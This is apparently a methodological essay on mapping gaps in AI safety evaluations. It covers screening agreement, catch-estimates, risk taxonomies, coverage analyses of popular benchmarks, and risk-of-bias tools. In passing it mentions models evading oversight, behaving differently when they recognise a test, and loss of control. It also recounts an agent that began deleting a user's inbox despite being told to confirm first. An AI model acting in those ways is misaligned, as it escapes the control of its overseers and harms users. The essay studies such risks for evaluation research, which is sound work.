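| Family | Benchmarks that measure the same thing or share an origin | 1 | 1 |
| Composite | Several benchmarks presented together under one name | 1 | 0 |
| Benchmark | A dataset or task with its scoring method | 4 | 1 |
| Split | Part of a benchmark, such as one type of harm | 20 | 1 |
| Metric | A scoring rule applied to the results | 40 | 1 |

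The suite has four benchmarks, each with five types of harm and two scores per type, which makes 40 metrics. The suite and the trial look equally important if we count families, but the suite looks 40 times as important if we count metrics, although nobody has done any more testing. Real counts also change with the level. Reuel and colleagues' 635 benchmarks belong to 62 families, so a count of families would be about a tenth as large.

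Benchmarks are the most sensible unit for the total, with each exercise or trial counting as one. A benchmark's splits are useful for deciding which cells it belongs in, because one benchmark often covers several hazards. A suite's average score shouldn't count. For a published record with five benchmark scores and their mean, Reuel and colleagues keep the mean for display but leave it out of wider comparisons.

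The protocol needs a rule for datasets that reuse older material. Röttger and colleagues found 34 such datasets from 2024, ten of which contain only reused material. Their total for the year is 59 if every dataset counts, 49 if wholly reused datasets are excluded, and 25 if any reuse rules a dataset out. One wholly reused dataset, QHarm, comes from an earlier Anthropic dataset. A map could count a wholly reused dataset only if its makers changed the task or the scoring, and count a partly reused one with a link to its source. Users could then see when several bubbles on the map rely on the same few hundred questions.

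Whatever unit a map counts, its published numbers should add up. Reuel and colleagues describe collecting 518 benchmarks from one source and 37 from another, then merging 15 pairs of duplicates. That leaves 540, but the published total is 635. The catalogue may have grown after they wrote the description, but readers can't tell whether it did.

### Agreement between screeners

Two people should screen each record without seeing each other's decisions. This catches mistakes, and it also shows whether the rules are clear enough for different people to apply in the same way. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

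κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of records on which the two people agreed. *P*ₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each said yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Correcting for chance matters because most records in a map's search are irrelevant. Suppose two people screen 1,000 records and each accepts 20, but only ten records are accepted by both. They agree on 980 records, or 98 per cent. By chance alone they would agree on 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96 per cent, so kappa is only 0.49. Kappa gives a better idea of how much they disagree about what to include, since each person rejected half of what the other accepted.

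Kappa also depends on which records the team checks. In *Fairness or Fallacy?*, four people reached 0.94, but on only ten records, five from the final map and five from the rejects. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) has a much stronger test, in which three people screened 214 records and reached 0.877 on a version of kappa for more than two people. According to the paper, leaving out the 21 records that someone couldn't decide on would make agreement look better than it was.

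One person's decisions can vary too. For *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a single reviewer did the main screening, and three people later screened 37 records as a check. The original reviewer and one colleague agreed on 89.2 per cent of them. But the original reviewer rejected three papers after accepting them the first time. Those papers were borderline, and a second screener or a clearer rule might have exposed the difficulty earlier.

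People who agree on screening may still disagree on coding, which decides the cell where a test appears. The two coders in *Frontier Lag* couldn't reliably agree even on which model a paper mainly tested. So a team should calculate kappa separately for each important field, such as hazard and test design.

Reuel and colleagues provide the best evidence that a registered procedure is feasible in this field. Before designing their reporting system, they reviewed papers that give advice on evaluating AI. They started with 748 candidates, kept 103 after reading titles and abstracts, and ended with 52. They published their reasons for rejecting papers at the last stage: 24 were too narrow, ten were too old, seven were irrelevant, six were not research papers, and one was the Chinese paper. Two people then separately coded 730 recommendations from the 52 papers, and a third settled disagreements.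 Agreement (kappa) was between 0.865 and 0.895 for the three fields that allowed only one category.

Those are high scores for categories as vague as "challenge" and "consideration", but they measure agreement on coding, and Reuel and colleagues give no figure for screening. A full gap map would also be a much larger job, with perhaps 20 to 40 times as many records to screen, and sorting evaluations by hazard could be harder than sorting advice. Still, the review is good evidence that registered rules and double coding can work in AI research.

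### Estimating what two searches missed

Even perfect screening can't recover an evaluation that the search never found. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. If half the second batch is marked, the first catch probably contained about half the fish. For two separate searches, the same reasoning gives

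*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of eligible evaluations that each search found, *m* is the number that both found, and *N* is the estimated total.

In an invented example, one search finds 120 evaluations, another finds 80, and 40 appear in both. The estimated total is 120 × 80 / 40, or 240. Together the searches find 160 different evaluations, so they probably miss about 80.

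The formula assumes that finding an evaluation in one search doesn't make it any more or less likely to turn up in the other. Copying between teams breaks this assumption. Suppose the second team adds 20 evaluations it had missed from the first team's list. The second list now has 100 evaluations and the overlap is 60, so the estimated total falls to 120 × 100 / 60, or 200. The two lists together still contain the same 160 evaluations, but the estimated number missing has halved from 80 to 40. Even without copying, differences in how well known the evaluations are have a similar effect, because both teams will find the famous benchmarks and may both overlook an obscure one.

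The formula can also overestimate the total. In Reuel and colleagues' literature review, the database searches and the suggestions from experts and references produced 55 entries in the final stage, with three papers appearing twice. However those 55 divide between the two routes, the formula gives at most 27 × 28 / 3, or 252 papers, while the review included 52. But the experts had already seen the search results when they suggested papers, so they had little reason to repeat one, which keeps the overlap low and makes the estimate too high. The estimate is also unstable because the overlap is so small. A fourth shared paper would cut the maximum to about 190.

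Röttger and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both publish their full lists, so someone could match them to make a rough estimate for safety benchmarks. They would first have to remove entries that only one team's rules allow, such as tests of images, and then match names by hand, because Reuel and colleagues' software identified the right benchmark for only 77.4 per cent of a sample of names. Every missed match raises the estimate. In the invented example, missing ten of the 40 matches would raise it from 240 to 320. For a new map, it is better to plan two independent searches from the start.

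### A model protocol

The protocol below is for a map of three risks: help with making biological weapons, cheating on assigned tasks and emotional dependence among users. The dates and thresholds are illustrative.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Question | Which evaluations exist for each risk, and what methods do they use? |
| System | Any general-purpose AI model or product that produces text, with or without tools. |
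| Hazard | The three risks, as defined in an attached dictionary with an example for each label. |
| Baseline | Optional. Coders record any comparison. |
| Measured behaviour | Anything the system does, or people do with it, that bears directly on a listed risk. |
| Test design | Fixed question sets, simulated tasks, red-teaming exercises and trials with human participants. |
| Capability tests | Eligible if the task is itself a step towards a listed risk. |
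| Sources | Papers, preprints, system cards and blog posts that state the system, task and scoring method. Private tests are eligible on the same terms. Coders record source type and access. |
| Language | Search in English and Chinese. List any report that the team can't read. |
| Dates | Evaluations that first became public between 1 January 2020 and 31 December 2026. |
| Unit of count | One benchmark, exercise or trial. Suites link to their parts and add nothing to the total. Wholly reused tests count only if the task or scoring is new. |
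| Search | Two people run a keyword search. Two others ask developers for evaluations and follow citations. The pairs don't share results until both finish. Attach the exact search terms. |
| Screening | Two people screen every record separately, and a third settles disagreements. If kappa is below 0.80 in a trial of 200 records, clarify the rules and repeat with new records. |
| Coding | Two people code every evaluation separately. Report kappa for risk, test design and system. |
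| Analysis | Report the number of evaluations in each cell, the total without repeats, the reasons for exclusions and an estimate of how many both searches missed. |
| Attachments | Coding form, quality appraisal tool, update plan and a list of evaluations the team already knew. |
| Changes | Record the date and reason in the registered copy. Publish the counts under both the old and the new rule. |

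## Who chooses the rows and columns, and how far do they decide what looks like a gap?

A protocol for three risks has to define only those three, but a map of the whole field needs a full list of risks, and the people who write that list partly decide where the gaps will be. For example, if biased and toxic language share a row, one test of bias fills it, but if they have separate rows, the same test leaves the row for toxic language empty.

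### Campbell's rules for headings

White and colleagues tell teams to adopt a classification that the field already accepts and to change it where it doesn't fit. The interventions and outcomes in Campbell's disability map, for example, came from a World Health Organization matrix. If the field has no accepted classification, the team should look at the strategy documents of the main international bodies and of its own funder, then at project documents, then at earlier research. The first headings in the homelessness map came from an earlier review, and the team revised them heavily after consulting experts and other interested people.

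The headings should cover the whole topic without overlapping, so that each intervention has one obvious place. They should also be few and broad. White and colleagues suggest four to six main headings for the rows and four to six for the columns, with about five subheadings each, because long lists of narrow headings are hard to read and code.

A drawback of consulting funders and practitioners is that they ask for more categories because they like to see their own programme named. When a pilot turns up a study that doesn't fit, White and colleagues would rather broaden an existing heading than add a new one.

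The team's choice of advisers therefore affects where gaps appear. Advisers from computer security might want separate rows for phishing, malware and password theft, but accept a single row for psychological harm. Advisers from children's charities might want the opposite. Each map would tend to show most of its gaps in the area its advisers had divided most finely.

### Why AI risks don't fit the rules

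There is no accepted classification of AI risks for a gap map to adopt. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected existing lists of AI risks, and the March 2026 version of their database holds 1,725 entries from 74 documents. An earlier version had 777 entries from 43 documents, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025). The lists differ widely in scope. Slattery and colleagues distinguish 24 types of risk, and each document covers between one and 20 of them, with an average of eight.

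The rule against overlap is the hardest to keep. Housing support and addiction treatment are different services, and many studies evaluate only one of them, but a test of an AI system often measures an ability that could lead to several kinds of harm. A test of persuasion, for example, belongs in three rows, because a swindler could use a persuasive chatbot for fraud, a government could use it for propaganda, and the system itself might use the skill on operators who wanted to shut it down.

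Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, but they put each risk only in the most relevant one. This makes the totals simple. In a map of tests, it would create false gaps. If coders filed a test of AI-written disinformation under misuse, for example, it would be missing from the row for misinformation.

It is better to record a test's main target and its secondary ones separately, because counting or ignoring the secondary ones can remove or create a gap. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) does this for 40 benchmarks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. A risk is primary if the benchmark was designed to test it, and secondary if some test cases touch on it. No benchmark has robustness (behaving reliably when the wording or circumstances change) as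 a primary target, but seven cover it secondarily, so the robustness row is empty unless the map counts secondary targets.

### What each list shows and hides

Slattery and colleagues' list is the broadest candidate. It has seven domains and 24 subdomains, close to the size Campbell recommends. The team started with a 2022 list of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, used it to code the risks in the database, and added categories for those that didn't fit. These were most often failures of AI systems themselves, attacks on their security, and competition between developers. The final list includes subjects that most others omit, such as the welfare of AI systems, which appears in only two of the 74 documents.

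Its divisions are uneven, though. Cyberattacks share a subdomain with biological, nuclear and autonomous weapons, so ten hacking tests would fill that row even if nobody had tested whether a model helps people make a biological virus. The subdomain for dangerous capabilities also covers weapons and hacking. Social and environmental harm has six subdomains, including weak regulation and competition between developers, neither of which can be measured by testing a model. A map with these rows would almost certainly show one full row for weapons and several empty rows for social and environmental harm.

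One person coded each risk, with discussion where necessary, and Slattery and colleagues say that nobody has formally tested whether outsiders using the list would choose the same categories. They also left out documents in other languages and lists that cover only one kind of risk.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter list of eight risks in three groups. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliability and loss of control. Systemic risks cover effects on jobs and on human autonomy. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit started this series of reports, and nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on it, so its list is probably the closest thing to an international classification of AI risks. The list also separates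 cyberattacks from biological weapons, as most funders would want.

The 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks from the most advanced AI, partly because other bodies, including a United Nations panel, consider the broader issues. That division of work is reasonable, but a map that copied the 2026 headings would have no row for the 35 bias datasets that made up almost a quarter of the SafetyPrompts website's list in April 2025.

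The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which turns the AI Act into specific commitments for developers, has the shortest list. According to *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), the Code has four main systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. It also names 13 capabilities, such as planning far ahead, and nine propensities (tendencies such as making up facts). These headings would suit a regulator, or a company that has to show it complies. But job losses, privacy and emotional dependence have no obvious place among the four risks, and discrimination appears only as a propensity.

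Another option is to group tests by what they measure instead of by danger. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, distinguish capability (what a model can do), propensity (what it tends to do) and control (whether safeguards hold when a model tries to get round them). They also separate tests of behaviour from techniques that examine a model's internal workings. Grouping tests this way would show a funder, for example, that many tests measure whether models can deceive people and few check whether they do so unprompted. It wouldn't show whether any of those tests concern weapons or fraud, so it works better for the columns than for the rows.

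Even these categories overlap. A model gives true answers when it knows the facts and reports them honestly. Grey and Segerie point out that a model may therefore score higher for truthfulness by knowing more, without becoming more honest.

### Sorting 194,955 questions

Prandi and colleagues used the EU headings to find out how well popular benchmarks test for the risks in the Code. They read the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and chose five benchmarks that these companies report. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very difficult questions by experts in many fields. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, supplies 115,700 of them, and BBQ, which tests for social bias, supplies 58,492. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, has only 790.

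A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled each question with every capability and propensity it tests. From these labels, Prandi and colleagues calculated coverage of 88.2 per cent for harmful manipulation, 1.7 per cent for CBRN risks, 0.8 per cent for cyber offence and 0.4 per cent for loss of control. The model labelled no questions as testing AI research ability, self-replication or evading human oversight.

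The 88.2 per cent doesn't mean that most of the questions test manipulation. The Code doesn't state which capabilities and propensities contribute to each risk, so Prandi and colleagues decided this themselves. They linked five labels to manipulation:

- hallucination, or making up facts (104,640 questions)
- discriminatory bias (56,249)
- handling images, sound and other media (9,502)
- misalignment with human intent (813)
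- manipulation, persuasion or deception (642)

They added the five counts and divided by the number of questions, so a question with two of the labels counts twice. Counting only the last label would give a coverage of 0.3 per cent.

Most of the hallucination labels come from MMLU, where a factual question counts as a hallucination test because a wrong answer is a false statement. Prandi and colleagues call this coverage shallow. The model seems to have applied the labels for dangerous knowledge much more strictly. MMLU has sections on virology and computer security, yet only 16 of its questions received the CBRN label and 29 the label for offensive hacking. Either standard is defensible, but using a loose one for hallucination and a strict one for dangerous knowledge exaggerates the difference in coverage.

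If anything, the figure for loss of control overstates how well the tests cover it. Of the 844 labels behind it, 813 are for misalignment. Most of those questions ask about ethical theories from philosophy exams, and a model that answers them correctly may still lie.

### How far to trust the sorting

To check the model's labels, Prandi and colleagues drew a sample of 597 questions, with at least 30 from each benchmark. Researchers with expertise in AI safety, ethics and regulation labelled the sample independently and resolved disagreements by discussion. More than one expert labelled a fifth of the questions, to measure how often the experts agreed, but the main text does not report the result. Three language models then labelled the same sample. Gemini agreed most closely with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

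These are good scores, but they mostly reflect the common labels. The model gave the CBRN label to only 17 of the 194,955 questions, and a sample of 597 would have about a one in 20 chance of including any of them. The check is therefore almost no help in estimating how many questions on weapons the model missed. Prandi and colleagues argue that their zeros would hold even with a significant margin of error. That is plausible for these benchmarks, since school and university exams rarely include questions about how an AI could copy itself onto another computer, but the sample doesn't establish it.

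The labels for Humanity's Last Exam look wrong. Gemini marked 1,852 of its 2,500 questions as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and the same number as tests of hallucination. Three-quarters of an academic exam is unlikely to test harmful intent, so Gemini probably attached the same set of labels to most of the difficult questions. Prandi and colleagues accept the result and praise the exam for covering harmful use. Labels from this exam also make up more than half of the 3,396 behind the CBRN figure, so even 1.7 per cent is probably far too high.

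Counting questions is also a problem because it gives most weight to the largest collections. MMLU's standard test has only about 14,000 questions, but the count of 115,700 appears to include roughly 100,000 training questions, which developers don't use to score models. The table below compares three ways of counting. The last column is a judgement about each benchmark's main purpose.

| Label | Questions | Share of all questions | Benchmarks with at least one such question | Benchmarks made for it |
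|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 | 53.7% | 6 | 1 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% | 6 | 1 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | 0.3% | 6 | 0 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 | 0.02% | 2 | 0 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.01% | 2 | 0 |
| AI research ability | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Gap maps usually count a category as covered if it has at least one test. The six benchmarks cover all four systemic risks and 17 of the 22 capabilities and propensities if one question is enough, but only two of the 22 if a benchmark has to be designed to test the category. When Prandi and colleagues averaged the results with equal weight for each benchmark, hallucination still came first, at 61.6 per cent.

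Adding the missing tests would barely change a count of questions. Grey and Segerie mention RE-Bench, a 2024 test of AI research ability with seven tasks, on which the human comparison group spent more than 568 hours. Li, Fung and colleagues list RepliBench, which has 86 tasks on self-replication. Together these 93 tasks would make up 0.05 per cent of the questions in the enlarged collection, though the two tests would be two of its eight benchmarks.

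Prandi and colleagues set out to examine the benchmarks that companies commonly cite in public, and they don't claim that these are the only tests. Their survey of company documents includes tests that both OpenAI and Anthropic used from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They explain why they left tests of coding and mathematics out of their analysis, but not why they left out the SecureBio tests. Their study is good evidence that a regulator can learn very little about weapons, hacking or loss of control from six popular benchmarks, but not that nobody tests for these things.

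### Full rows can still be narrow

Li, Fung and colleagues looked specifically for safety tests of AI agents, so they found many of the kind that Prandi and colleagues left out. Their matrix maps 40 benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, against ten risks. The row for risks from several agents interacting has the most benchmarks, with nine. Memory has seven, and autonomy and privacy have six each.

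The nine multi-agent benchmarks cover varied subjects, including joint fraud on a social media platform, secret price coordination, and leaks of private information through messages between agents. But all nine run in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and give the agents a fixed set of tools. Six measure only unsafe behaviour, so agents that refused to do anything could look perfectly safe. None tests how one agent's error spreads through a system that people use. A funder who saw only the number of benchmarks might well assume the area was covered and spend the money elsewhere.

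The memory row has a similar weakness. Six of its seven benchmarks deal only with memory, and all six involve an attacker, who typically plants false or malicious information for the agent to find. None of the six tests what happens when an agent shortens its own history to save space and loses a safety instruction. Li, Fung and colleagues connect this failure to real incidents, such as one in February 2026, when a user, Summer Yue, reported that an agent had started deleting an inbox after being told to confirm before acting.

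A row's heading can also be broader than the tests under it. The row for environment and ecosystem risks is supposed to cover financial liability and malicious software components as well as physical accidents, but all three of its main benchmarks are about simulated household robots.

Li, Fung and colleagues could identify these limits because they recorded how each benchmark works as well as which risk it covers. They coded where the pressure to misbehave comes from, how realistic the environment is, which tools the agent has, how the benchmark scores behaviour, whether it assesses single actions or longer patterns, and whether it also measures usefulness. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 use sandboxes and only one uses live websites or services. If a map had their five levels of realism as columns, the multi-agent row would have nine benchmarks in one cell and none in the other four.

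The realism of a test could make a large difference to its results. OpenAgentSafety, which gives agents real tools inside an isolated computer system, found unsafe behaviour in 50 to 86 per cent of the tasks where it was possible, even when the request was harmless. In ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools, the safest agent failed 23.9 per cent of the time. The benchmarks use different tasks and agents, so realism may not explain the whole difference, but the difference is still a good reason to give realism a column.

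One person, the first author, filled in the matrix, and three language models then checked it for mistakes. They suggested no change to 99.1 per cent of 450 cells, including those for five related works outside the main 40. Li, Fung and colleagues warn that this figure probably overstates reliability, because the models had access to the existing answers. Using models to find errors is still safer than having one assign every label, as long as a second person also codes the tests independently.

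### Eight benchmarks under two lists

The effect of the headings is easiest to see when the tests stay the same. The table places eight well-known benchmarks under the headings from Slattery and colleagues and from Bengio and colleagues. The headings are shortened, and some placements are debatable.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Slattery and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
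| BBQ | Social bias in answers | Unfair discrimination | No row |
| TruthfulQA | Repeating common falsehoods | False information | Reliability |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic endings to unfinished sentences | Toxic content | No row |
| HarmBench | Obeying harmful requests, including under attack | Toxic content; disinformation; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud | Criminal activity; manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
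| XSTest | Refusing harmless requests | Lack of capability, loosely | Reliability, loosely |
| WMDP | Knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | Weapons and cyberattacks; dangerous capabilities | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
| MACHIAVELLI | Unethical behaviour in text games | AI pursuing its own goals | Loss of control |
| AgentHarm | Carrying out harmful tasks with tools | Disinformation; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud | Criminal activity; manipulation; cyberattacks |

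Under Bengio and colleagues' headings, the benchmarks fill six of the eight rows, or 75 per cent. Only the rows for jobs and human autonomy are empty. Under Slattery and colleagues' headings, they fill nine of the 24 subdomains, or 38 per cent. If the map shows only the seven domains, they fill four, or 57 per cent. Bengio and colleagues' list has the highest coverage even though it has no place for two of the eight benchmarks.

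Removing tests can also create a gap under one list but not another. Without HarmBench and WMDP, the row for biological and chemical weapons in Bengio and colleagues' list would be empty. The matching row in Slattery and colleagues' list would still look full, because it would include AgentHarm, which covers cybercrime.

Grouping the eight benchmarks by what they measure produces another gap, because none of them tests control. WMDP tests capability, while BBQ, RealToxicityPrompts, HarmBench, XSTest and MACHIAVELLI mainly test propensity. TruthfulQA and AgentHarm test both, since completing a harmful task, for example, takes some skill as well as willingness. A map limited to agents would include only MACHIAVELLI and AgentHarm under Li, Fung and colleagues' rules, because the other six test what a model writes rather than what it does.

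### Whether to fix the categories

There are good reasons to keep the headings fixed. If they stay the same, a row that goes from four tests to twelve shows that researchers have published more tests, or at least that the team has found more. Fixed headings also keep a team from creating gaps afterwards, as other protocol rules do.

AI changes too fast for a permanent list of rows. Li, Fung and colleagues found two agent-safety benchmarks from 2023 and 40 by early 2026. Risks from interacting AI systems appear in only 7 per cent of the documents that Slattery and colleagues collected, although nine benchmarks now test for them. A team that had taken its rows from a typical document would have had to put those nine in other rows or leave them out. White and colleagues advise broadening existing headings, which would keep the map readable but could make the new benchmarks hard to find within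 a general row for loss of control.

Adding rows can make trends misleading. Suppose a map has 20 tests of loss of control. Over the next year, researchers publish five more, and the map-makers move eight tests to a new row for interacting agents. The count in the original row falls to 17, which looks like declining interest, although it would have risen to 25 under the old headings.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the main headings unchanged for several years and add subheadings only on announced dates. When the team adds one, it should recode the older tests and publish the old and new counts side by side. The map also needs a row for eligible tests that fit nowhere else, and the team could consider a new subheading once, say, five similar tests are in that row. Slattery and colleagues built their list in much the same way, revising the categories until they covered the items that had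 not fit.

If coders also note details such as "biological weapons", the team can re-sort tests under the headings used by Slattery and colleagues, Bengio and colleagues, or the EU without rereading the papers. Users can then check whether a gap remains under a different list. In the eight-benchmark example, the categories for effects on jobs and on human autonomy are empty under both lists, so the choice between those lists doesn't explain these gaps.

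## Can risk-of-bias tools be used on an AI safety evaluation?

Even with good headings, an evidence gap map can give a careless test as much weight as a careful one. Medical reviewers judge studies with risk-of-bias tools, which are structured lists of questions about what could have made a study's result systematically wrong. Nobody appears to have published such a tool for safety tests of language models. Reviewers can still use the clinical tools for much of the assessment, but a benchmark, a score on that benchmark and a trial with human participants each need a different one.

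### How RoB 2 works

Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews in medicine, recommends the RoB 2 tool for randomised trials. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. Reviewers choose one result from a trial and work through five domains, each covering one way bias can enter. In each domain they answer fairly factual signalling questions, such as whether the people measuring the outcome knew who had received the treatment. The possible answers are yes, probably yes, probably no, no, and no information.

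An algorithm uses the answers to propose a judgement for each domain: "low risk of bias", "some concerns" or "high risk". The overall rating is normally the worst of the five domain judgements, but "some concerns" in several domains can also lead to an overall rating of "high risk". Reviewers can overrule the algorithm if they explain why.

A human-uplift trial that gives some amateurs a chatbot and others only a search engine is an ordinary randomised trial, so RoB 2 can be used on it without changes.

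| RoB 2 domain | What could go wrong in the uplift trial |
|---|---|
| Randomisation | A researcher who can see the next assignment steers able volunteers into one group |
| Deviations from the intended intervention | People in the search-engine group use a chatbot on their phones |
| Missing outcome data | Discouraged people in the search-engine group drop out |
| Measurement of the outcome | The person marking the work knows who had the chatbot |
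| Selection of the reported result | Researchers count progress in several ways and publish the most striking count |

Secret chatbot use is probably the hardest of these to prevent, and it makes the model look safer. Suppose 20 per cent of people finish the procedure without a chatbot and 40 per cent finish with one. If 30 per cent of the search-engine group secretly use an equally helpful chatbot, 26 per cent of that group will finish, and the measured uplift will fall from 20 percentage points to 14.

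Whether the 14 is wrong depends on the question. Reviewers using RoB 2 must state whether they want the effect of being assigned a treatment or the effect of actually using it. A company could accept 14 if it wants to know what its model adds when other chatbots are already available, but a regulator who wants to know how much a chatbot helps an amateur could not.

Participants in an uplift trial will always know whether they have a chatbot. Sterne, Savović and colleagues (2019) report in *RoB 2* that many users of the earlier Cochrane tool marked trials down just because participants knew their assignment. Under RoB 2, an unblinded trial can still be rated at low risk of bias for deviations from the intended intervention if knowing the assignment didn't distort what people did.

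A risk-of-bias rating applies to one result, so a single trial can have several ratings. A machine-logged count of completed steps might be at low risk of bias, while participants' opinions of how much the chatbot helped might not be. Minozzi et al. (2022) found that many reviews had wrongly given one rating to a whole study.

### Why Cochrane advises against scores

Cochrane strongly discourages reducing quality to a single score, such as a mark out of ten, though a score for each evaluation would be easy to show on a map. *Do not use quality scales* is the first of seven principles in *The Cochrane Collaboration's tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials*, which describes RoB 2's predecessor.

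*Assessing risk of bias in included studies* (Higgins, Altman and Sterne, 2017) gives several reasons not to rate a study with a total score. A total requires weighting each flaw, and it is hard to justify making one worth twice as many points as another. Research has also found that scales are unreliable guides to a study's validity, and readers can't see from a total where a study went wrong. Scales often reward good reporting, too. The Jadad scale, developed for trials in pain research, gives a lot of credit for describing methods but omits whether anyone could foresee the next participant's assignment.

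The same problem appears when people score AI evaluations. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on each of nine kinds of information, then averaged the scores. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model and an update from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, both averaged 0.89. OpenAI gave minimal information on eight of the nine items and none on integrity, which covers how evaluators are selected and paid. METR discussed its limitations and review process fully but gave no information on the evaluators, their access to the model or integrity. A reader couldn't tell from the average what information to ask each organisation for.

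Staufer and colleagues scored only how well evaluations were reported, so a report gets full marks for review if it states that nobody reviewed the evaluation and justifies this. That suits their aim of improving reporting, but it means a bad test can still score well. Audit cards, like the evaluation cards from Reuel and colleagues, can supply the facts for a risk-of-bias judgement, but a reviewer still has to assess the risk from those facts.

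### Which tool fits which evaluation

COSMIN, a set of standards for health questionnaires and other measuring instruments, is the best starting point for assessing a benchmark. Reviewers use it to check whether the questions are relevant and cover the whole subject, whether scores relate to other measures as theory predicts, and whether repeated measurements agree. For a benchmark of emotional dependence, they would want psychologists' views on the questions and evidence that chatbots with bad scores make real users more dependent.

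Some of COSMIN's statistics would be hard to use on AI. Testing whether a questionnaire measures a single trait usually takes answers from hundreds of patients. There are far fewer important AI models, and many are versions of each other, so their answers aren't independent.

The closest match for a single reported score is one half of *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), the 18 signalling questions about how somebody measured a model's performance. The other half has 16 questions about how developers built the model. The tool is designed for models that predict a patient's health, for example their chance of heart disease within ten years.

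Moons and colleagues use the word "bias" only for the measurement of a model's performance, where a reported score can differ from the true one. A model still being developed has no true performance to compare against, so they judge its development for quality instead. A model can therefore be badly built and still have a trustworthy score, or the reverse. Likewise, a low risk of bias in an AI safety evaluation means that the reported danger is probably about right, even if that danger is severe.

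One of the 18 questions is whether the evaluators avoided data leakage, in which material from a model's development gets into its test. The same problem occurs when a chatbot trains on a benchmark's answers. Other questions don't apply to AI safety evaluations, such as whether the time between measuring a patient's characteristics and the outcome was appropriate.

QUADAS is for studies of diagnostic accuracy, which compare a medical test with the best available way of finding out whether a patient has the disease. Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues published the latest version, QUADAS-3, in February 2026. QUADAS is usually hard to apply to a safety evaluation, where the AI model would be the patient and dangerous behaviour the disease. Nobody knows for certain which models would help an attacker, so there is usually no better method to check the evaluation against. QUADAS is more useful for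 automated judges, the programs that decide whether a model's answer is harmful, because experts can read a sample of the same answers and reviewers can compare the judge's decisions with theirs.

Anyone appraising AI tests could also define the ideal study before assessing real ones, as QUADAS-3 users do. According to the University of Bristol's guide to the tool, users do this once for each question in the review. For emotional dependence, the ideal might be a year-long trial with ordinary users. Writing this down would give coders a common standard and make it obvious if every existing test fell well short of it.

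A version for AI is also planned, but *Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI* (2024) covers medical tests that use AI, such as software that reads scans, so it wouldn't settle how to judge whether a chatbot lies.

### Eight domains for AI tests

Under RoB 2's guidance, users should not add domains, so a version for AI would be a new tool. The list below combines parts of the clinical tools with problems specific to AI. As in PROBAST+AI, "yes" is always the reassuring answer.

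| Domain | Signalling question |
|---|---|
| Construct validity | Is there evidence, beyond the test's name, that it measures the stated risk? |
| Contamination | Can the evaluators show that the model didn't train on the questions or answers? |
| Elicitation | Did the model have the prompts, tools and number of attempts that a determined user would give it? |
| Automated judge | Did people check the judge on this model's answers, including enough harmful ones? |
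| Test recognition | Did the evaluators check whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test? |
| Sampling uncertainty | Is there a margin of error that allows for similar questions? |
| Selective reporting | Did the evaluators choose which scores to report before seeing the results? |
| Conflict of interest | Did someone with no stake in the result run the test and decide what to publish? |

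*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 studies that criticise benchmarks. It covers problems with construct validity, contamination and mistaking noise for a real difference. The review is good evidence that these problems belong on the list, but because it reviews criticisms, it can't establish how often they ruin a result.

Coders should record the likely direction of each bias, which is optional in RoB 2, because contamination can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A model trained on a list of forbidden requests may refuse those but still answer similar ones. A model trained on the answers to a hacking test gets a score that overstates its hacking ability.

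Weak elicitation, by contrast, nearly always makes a model look less capable. Evaluators may give the model a poor prompt or a single attempt, while an attacker could spend weeks trying. Readers can seldom check whether elicitation was weak. Of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined, seven gave minimal information on the evaluators' access and resources, and the other 13 gave none.

Errors by automated judges matter most when harmful answers are rare. Suppose 2 per cent of a model's answers are harmful, and a judge misses a tenth of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The measured rate will be 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.7 per cent, more than three times the true rate. Checking a random sample of answers won't necessarily show how many harmful ones the judge misses. Prandi and colleagues' check on their labels for weapons questions had the same weakness.

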